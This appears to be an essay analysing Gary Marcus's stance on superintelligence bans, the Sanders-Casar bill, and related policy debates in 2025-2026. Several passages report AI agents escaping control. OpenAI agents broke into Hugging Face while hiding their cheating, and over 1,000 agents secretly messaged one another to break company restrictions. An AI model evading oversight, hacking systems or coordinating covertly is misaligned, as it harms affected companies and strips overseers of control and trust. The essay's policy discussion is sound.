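The treaty by Scher and colleagues gives some idea of what enforcement might involve. It would prohibit training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. People could keep using existing models, but some of these took more than the upper limit to train. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the limit, and gpt-oss-120B roughly five times. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

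Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because each year developers need only about a third as many operations as the year before to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP could achieve in a little over four years what takes 10²⁴ now. They hope to exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but admit that the research limits may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They would also stop progress well short of superintelligence, before AGI that could automate AI research, and the halt might last decades.

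This has much greater downsides than the ban a skeptic could support at 2%. Marcus's preference for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI gives him another reason to hesitate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that approaches outside deep learning might need far less computing power, in which case limits on training runs would miss them. They would therefore consider extending the research restrictions to any approach that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If Marcus is right about hybrids, the ban could eventually cover the research he has spent years recommending.

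Scher and colleagues also respond to the fear of concentrated power. They accept that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but think the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This argument is weaker if superintelligence is unlikely. If the chance is 2%, the danger from those few people is remote, but inspectors would still be in the data centres from the start.

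Some proposed measures are less demanding than an outright ban. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start by requiring only that companies make a quantitative case before launch that their system will not overthrow the US government. Ball would not have supported even a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he said the outcome would not particularly worry him.

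A rule like that would hardly affect today's products, but if it applied only at launch, it might come too late, since a company could train a dangerous system before making its case. Narrowing the ban can therefore lower N along with c. Suppose the narrow rule prevents 40 units of harm instead of 100. At 2%, c has to stay below about 0.82, so a ban with a c of 1 is no longer worth having. At 20%, the limit is 10.

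### The charge that a ban endorses the hype

Other critics object to making superintelligence the subject of policy at all. In 2023, Bender called talk of AI taking over the world a sales technique, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that focusing on superintelligence could divert resources from more certain problems. After the statement was released, O'Sullivan argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that such talk presents AI companies as humanity's reluctant guardians and draws attention away from issues such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and discrimination but put its firmest obligations on very large models.

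O'Sullivan's example shows where a government directed its effort, but not that the government would have done more for warehouse workers if it had worried less about powerful models. A signatory writing in Asia Times answered the charge of hype by saying that superintelligence is a strategic goal backed by hundreds of billions of dollars. But Marcus and Newport do not dispute that companies are trying to build it. They doubt that the companies' present methods will work.

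The statement's wording gives a skeptic a better reply. FLI's preamble describes superintelligence within the decade as the companies' "stated goal" but doesn't predict that they will reach it, so Marcus could sign without endorsing anyone's forecast. The 2023 letter had made bolder claims about existing systems. The 2025 campaign may still have given the companies some free publicity, but a law against building superintelligence would hurt a company that raises money by promising it.

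## 2026: Marcus opposes a permanent ban and calls for a pause

The 2025 statement left it to legislators to work out a law. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Marcus publicly opposed it the same day.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

In their summary, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The ban would cover any system that could match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

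Separately, work on advanced AI would pause until a new Cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most capable systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

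The sponsors gave their reasons in a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked other companies. All three had also promised in earlier years to stop or delay development if the technology outpaced their safeguards, and Sanders and Casar wanted to hold them to those promises.

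Marcus was reacting to an outline. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. By the time they introduced the bill on 23 September, they had narrowed the definition. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that a system now had to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, not just match it. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the upper limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. It would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter.

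Other parts of the bill cover less capable systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, modifying their own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system could have one of these characteristics and still be far from superintelligence.

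Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was still unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Marcus's objections

Marcus agreed with more of the proposal than his headline suggested. He had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and still wanted one. He thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, and he was "OK with" a tweet in which Sanders called for an immediate global pause. But he opposed "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI".

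Marcus mainly objected that the ban would be permanent. Under the bill, a company could never get permission to build a superintelligence, however good its evidence of safety. Only Congress could lift the ban, by passing another law.

He also thought the ban was too broad. The summary forbade development, though it did not mention research as such, and a ban on systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks is roughly a ban on AGI. The September text partly addresses this objection, but it is still broader than the definition Marcus signed up to in 2025, under which a superintelligence must significantly outperform everyone at essentially everything.

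His third objection was that a unilateral ban was "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but American companies would have to stop whether or not China did. This worry is odd for a skeptic, because a country that bans superintelligence loses little for now if nobody is close to building it. The objection makes more sense if the ban lasts for decades, or if its definition covers useful systems that arrive much sooner.

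Marcus called the proposal naive about benchmarking (measuring what AI systems can do) but did not elaborate. His older argument about distribution shift suggests that whether a model counts as a superintelligence may depend on how closely the regulator's questions resemble its training data. He added that the proposal would "leave room for authoritarians to play games with the rules". He may have meant that an official who controls the test can decide whose system passes.

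Finally, he said the sponsors focused only on hypothetical future risks and not on current ones. He quoted the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who suggested a ban on banning things because of hypothetical risks. Marcus is poorly placed to make this objection, since the statement he signed in 2025 would restrict only a hypothetical technology. The bill would do more about existing dangers than the statement would, because the new agency would also deal with models that launch unauthorised cyberattacks.

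### Aguirre's alternative

At the end of his post, Marcus recommended wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, which organised both documents Marcus had signed. Under Aguirre's wording, developers could keep building narrow tools, along with systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

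| | What it restricts | What would lift the restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence, defined more broadly | A new law | Congress |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | A staffed department with clear rules, after which companies need charters | The new department |
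| Aguirre's wording | General systems more capable than those it exempts | Proof from the developer of sufficient alignment, control and oversight | An independent authority |

Aguirre's condition is easier to apply than the 2025 statement's because it puts the burden of proof on a particular developer and names somebody to judge the result, which the statement does not. It is also close to the safety review Marcus had described to the Senate. But it shares a weakness with the Sanders-Casar bill. The word "sufficient" leaves the authority plenty of room for judgement, so if authoritarians could manipulate the bill's rules, they could manipulate this condition too.

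Aguirre's wording also leaves out the 2025 statement's requirement of public consent, which means an authority could approve a system that most people did not want. Six days later Marcus accused the leading AI companies of doing something dangerous "without public consent", so that requirement still mattered to him.

Aguirre's rule would also take effect much sooner than the ban called for in the 2025 statement, because it could delay the next generation of models. Marcus therefore preferred a rule that was far stricter than the statement in the near term, though more lenient than the bill in the long term.

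Sanders knew about the conditional version of the ban. His March 2026 draft of a moratorium on new AI data centres quoted in full the 2025 statement's condition for lifting the prohibition (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The superintelligence ban he announced in September did not include that condition. Marcus could therefore oppose the bill without going back on his signature, since he had signed a call for a prohibition that could be lifted.

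### The boycott and "incorrigible AI"

On 9 September Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. The immediate prompt was a post by Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. He was backing up Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030.

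Marcus conceded that some of this might be marketing. But the companies admitted the danger and had no serious plan for dealing with it. He did not think the government had one either. He had been optimistic when he testified in 2023, but Congress had voted on nothing substantial since, and he had "lost faith". He still preferred government action to a boycott, which he called a last but possibly necessary resort.

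Marcus wanted companies to pause building, "or at least deploying", what he called *incorrigible AI*, meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. (AI safety researchers usually use "corrigible" more narrowly, for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down.) He also wanted them to stop giving such systems internet access until there were better technical and political answers. His willingness to settle for a pause on deployment matches what he told Senator Hawley in 2023, when he was unsure that training had to stop.

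Marcus repeated that he saw no reason for a permanent ban on superintelligence. He said his p(doom) was low but his "p(dystopia)" was high, and gave no number for either. He seems to have used "dystopia" to mean a world damaged by catastrophes that fall short of extinction. His examples were AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

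Marcus argued that the problem was that people were rapidly giving too much power to machines that were too unreliable to trust, not that the machines were "too smart". He contrasted LLMs, which produce their output partly by chance, with deterministic programs such as search engines and route planners, which had never unexpectedly hacked a website.

The comparison does not fairly test determinism. A route planner cannot hack a website because nobody has given it the means to, which is Marcus's own point about access. A deterministic program can also make the same mistake every time.

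The separation of unreliability from intelligence is also doubtful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, they were looking for answers to an assignment. Axios reported that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. They were unreliable in that they disobeyed, but weaker agents would have failed to break in, so greater ability made the same disobedience more harmful.

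Marcus expected people to ask why Americans should stop if China would not, and he answered that it was time to make a deal with China. This is a reasonable reply, but Sanders and Casar could have given him the same one a week earlier, when he objected that their ban was unilateral. An American pause or boycott would also hold back American companies, but unlike a permanent ban, it would let them start again later.

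### Rejecting extinction by 2030

The next day Marcus criticized the people who had given him his evidence. Coxon had told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) said that neither Cooper nor his own readers needed to worry about that. He thought that Coxon was well placed to report what people at the companies believed, but that those people's technical skill did not make them experts on how the world or a war works.

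Marcus argued that for a machine takeover to end in extinction, machines would have to want to take over, which he did not expect "anytime soon". They would also have to be superintelligent, which he said was not true yet, "though presumably true eventually", and people would have to fail to unplug them. He had also never seen a convincing explanation of how the machines would then kill every last human.

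He also blamed "Doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity, for making the companies richer and more powerful. Every time they warn that AI will kill everyone, he wrote, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He offered no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had other reasons to be interested. His examples of the doomers' skill at publicity included "the Pause letter", which he had signed. In 2023 he had dismissed much the same complaint from Bender, who said that talk of AI taking over the world helped to sell AI.

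Marcus kept warning about nearer dangers through the autumn. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that he said on Fox Business on 5 October that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough. After a wave of hacks later that month, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* that it was "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI had been a net detriment to society. His list of harms included phishing, deepfake pornography, disinformation and surveillance, none of which requires anything close to AGI.

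### How his forecast stood at the end of 2026

Around the end of 2024, Marcus backed his skepticism with a bet against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was bullish about AI progress. They took ten tasks from two of Marcus's earlier essays, such as following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

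At those odds, the bet favoured Marcus if AI had more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of falling short, so he did not need to be very confident that it would. The bet was still open in December 2026, with just over a year to run.

The hardest result for a skeptic came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, mathlib, confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

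Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but warned against reading too much into it. Alpöge had guided the AI for months, which would have been unnecessary if AGI had arrived. The work also depended on Lean and on mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised over many years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing similar, and answers in those fields are much harder to check. Marcus compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an astonishing feat that did not generalise to much else.

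He also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted the next day that this figure was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages. That is still far too long for anyone to read.

Marcus is right that the proof does not show that AGI has arrived. His comparison with Deep Blue is less persuasive, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model. His point about checking answers is better, but it doesn't necessarily favour a long timeline. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same point, in comments Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expected the methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including building better AI. He added that a week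 before the proof, forecasters had not expected one until 2035.

Developers can test parts of AI research this way, by measuring whether a change makes a model cheaper to train or better at a benchmark. Checking whether a research idea is worth pursuing is harder, so Marcus's distinction between mathematics and open-ended work still matters there.

The proof also creates a difficulty for Marcus on his own theory. He has argued for years that neural networks need to work alongside symbolic tools, and Lean is a symbolic tool. If companies are now combining the two so successfully, his doubts about LLMs on their own are weaker grounds for thinking AGI is far off.

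The evidence on reliability supported Marcus more. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had worked out how to reach the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Because the agents found their own way onto the internet, Marcus's proposal that companies stop giving such systems access may not be enough.

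On 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) also mentioned evidence from business, including many studies that found little return on AI spending and what he called the "Klarna effect", in which companies make extravagant claims about AI and later rehire people. Poor returns can have other causes, such as high prices or clumsy adoption, so this is weaker evidence of unreliability than the agents' escape.

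In the same post, Marcus admitted one mistake about financial timing, saying high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He also said AI systems were still poor at following instructions. He acknowledged an argument that they were improving, but doubted they would improve fast enough to justify the investment.

In *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) revisited Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus made in 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. Lovely wrote that nobody knows whether or when AI will stop improving, and that it is increasingly dangerous to pretend otherwise. Marcus's forecast of the pace of AI progress looks worse than it did in 2025, but his warnings about trust have held up well.

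### What a shorter timeline would change

A shorter timeline would strengthen most of Marcus's reasons for supporting the 2025 statement. In his review that September, he had complained that alignment was unsolved and that governments were complacent. Both problems become more urgent if researchers have five years rather than thirty.

A higher chance that superintelligence is near would weaken the argument that a ban costs almost nothing because there is nothing yet to ban. A ban that takes effect soon could stop products that people want. But a higher chance would also strengthen the case for accepting that cost. In the earlier illustration, raising the chance of superintelligence from 2% to 20% made a ban worth having even if it cost about twelve times as much.

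Marcus's doubts about extinction would hardly change, because they depend on how many people there are and how widely they are spread. His case for a pause would hardly change either, because it depends on how untrustworthy the systems are and how much access they have. More reliable systems would weaken that case, as Marcus has acknowledged: "If the frontier labs get their house in order, we can lift the ban."
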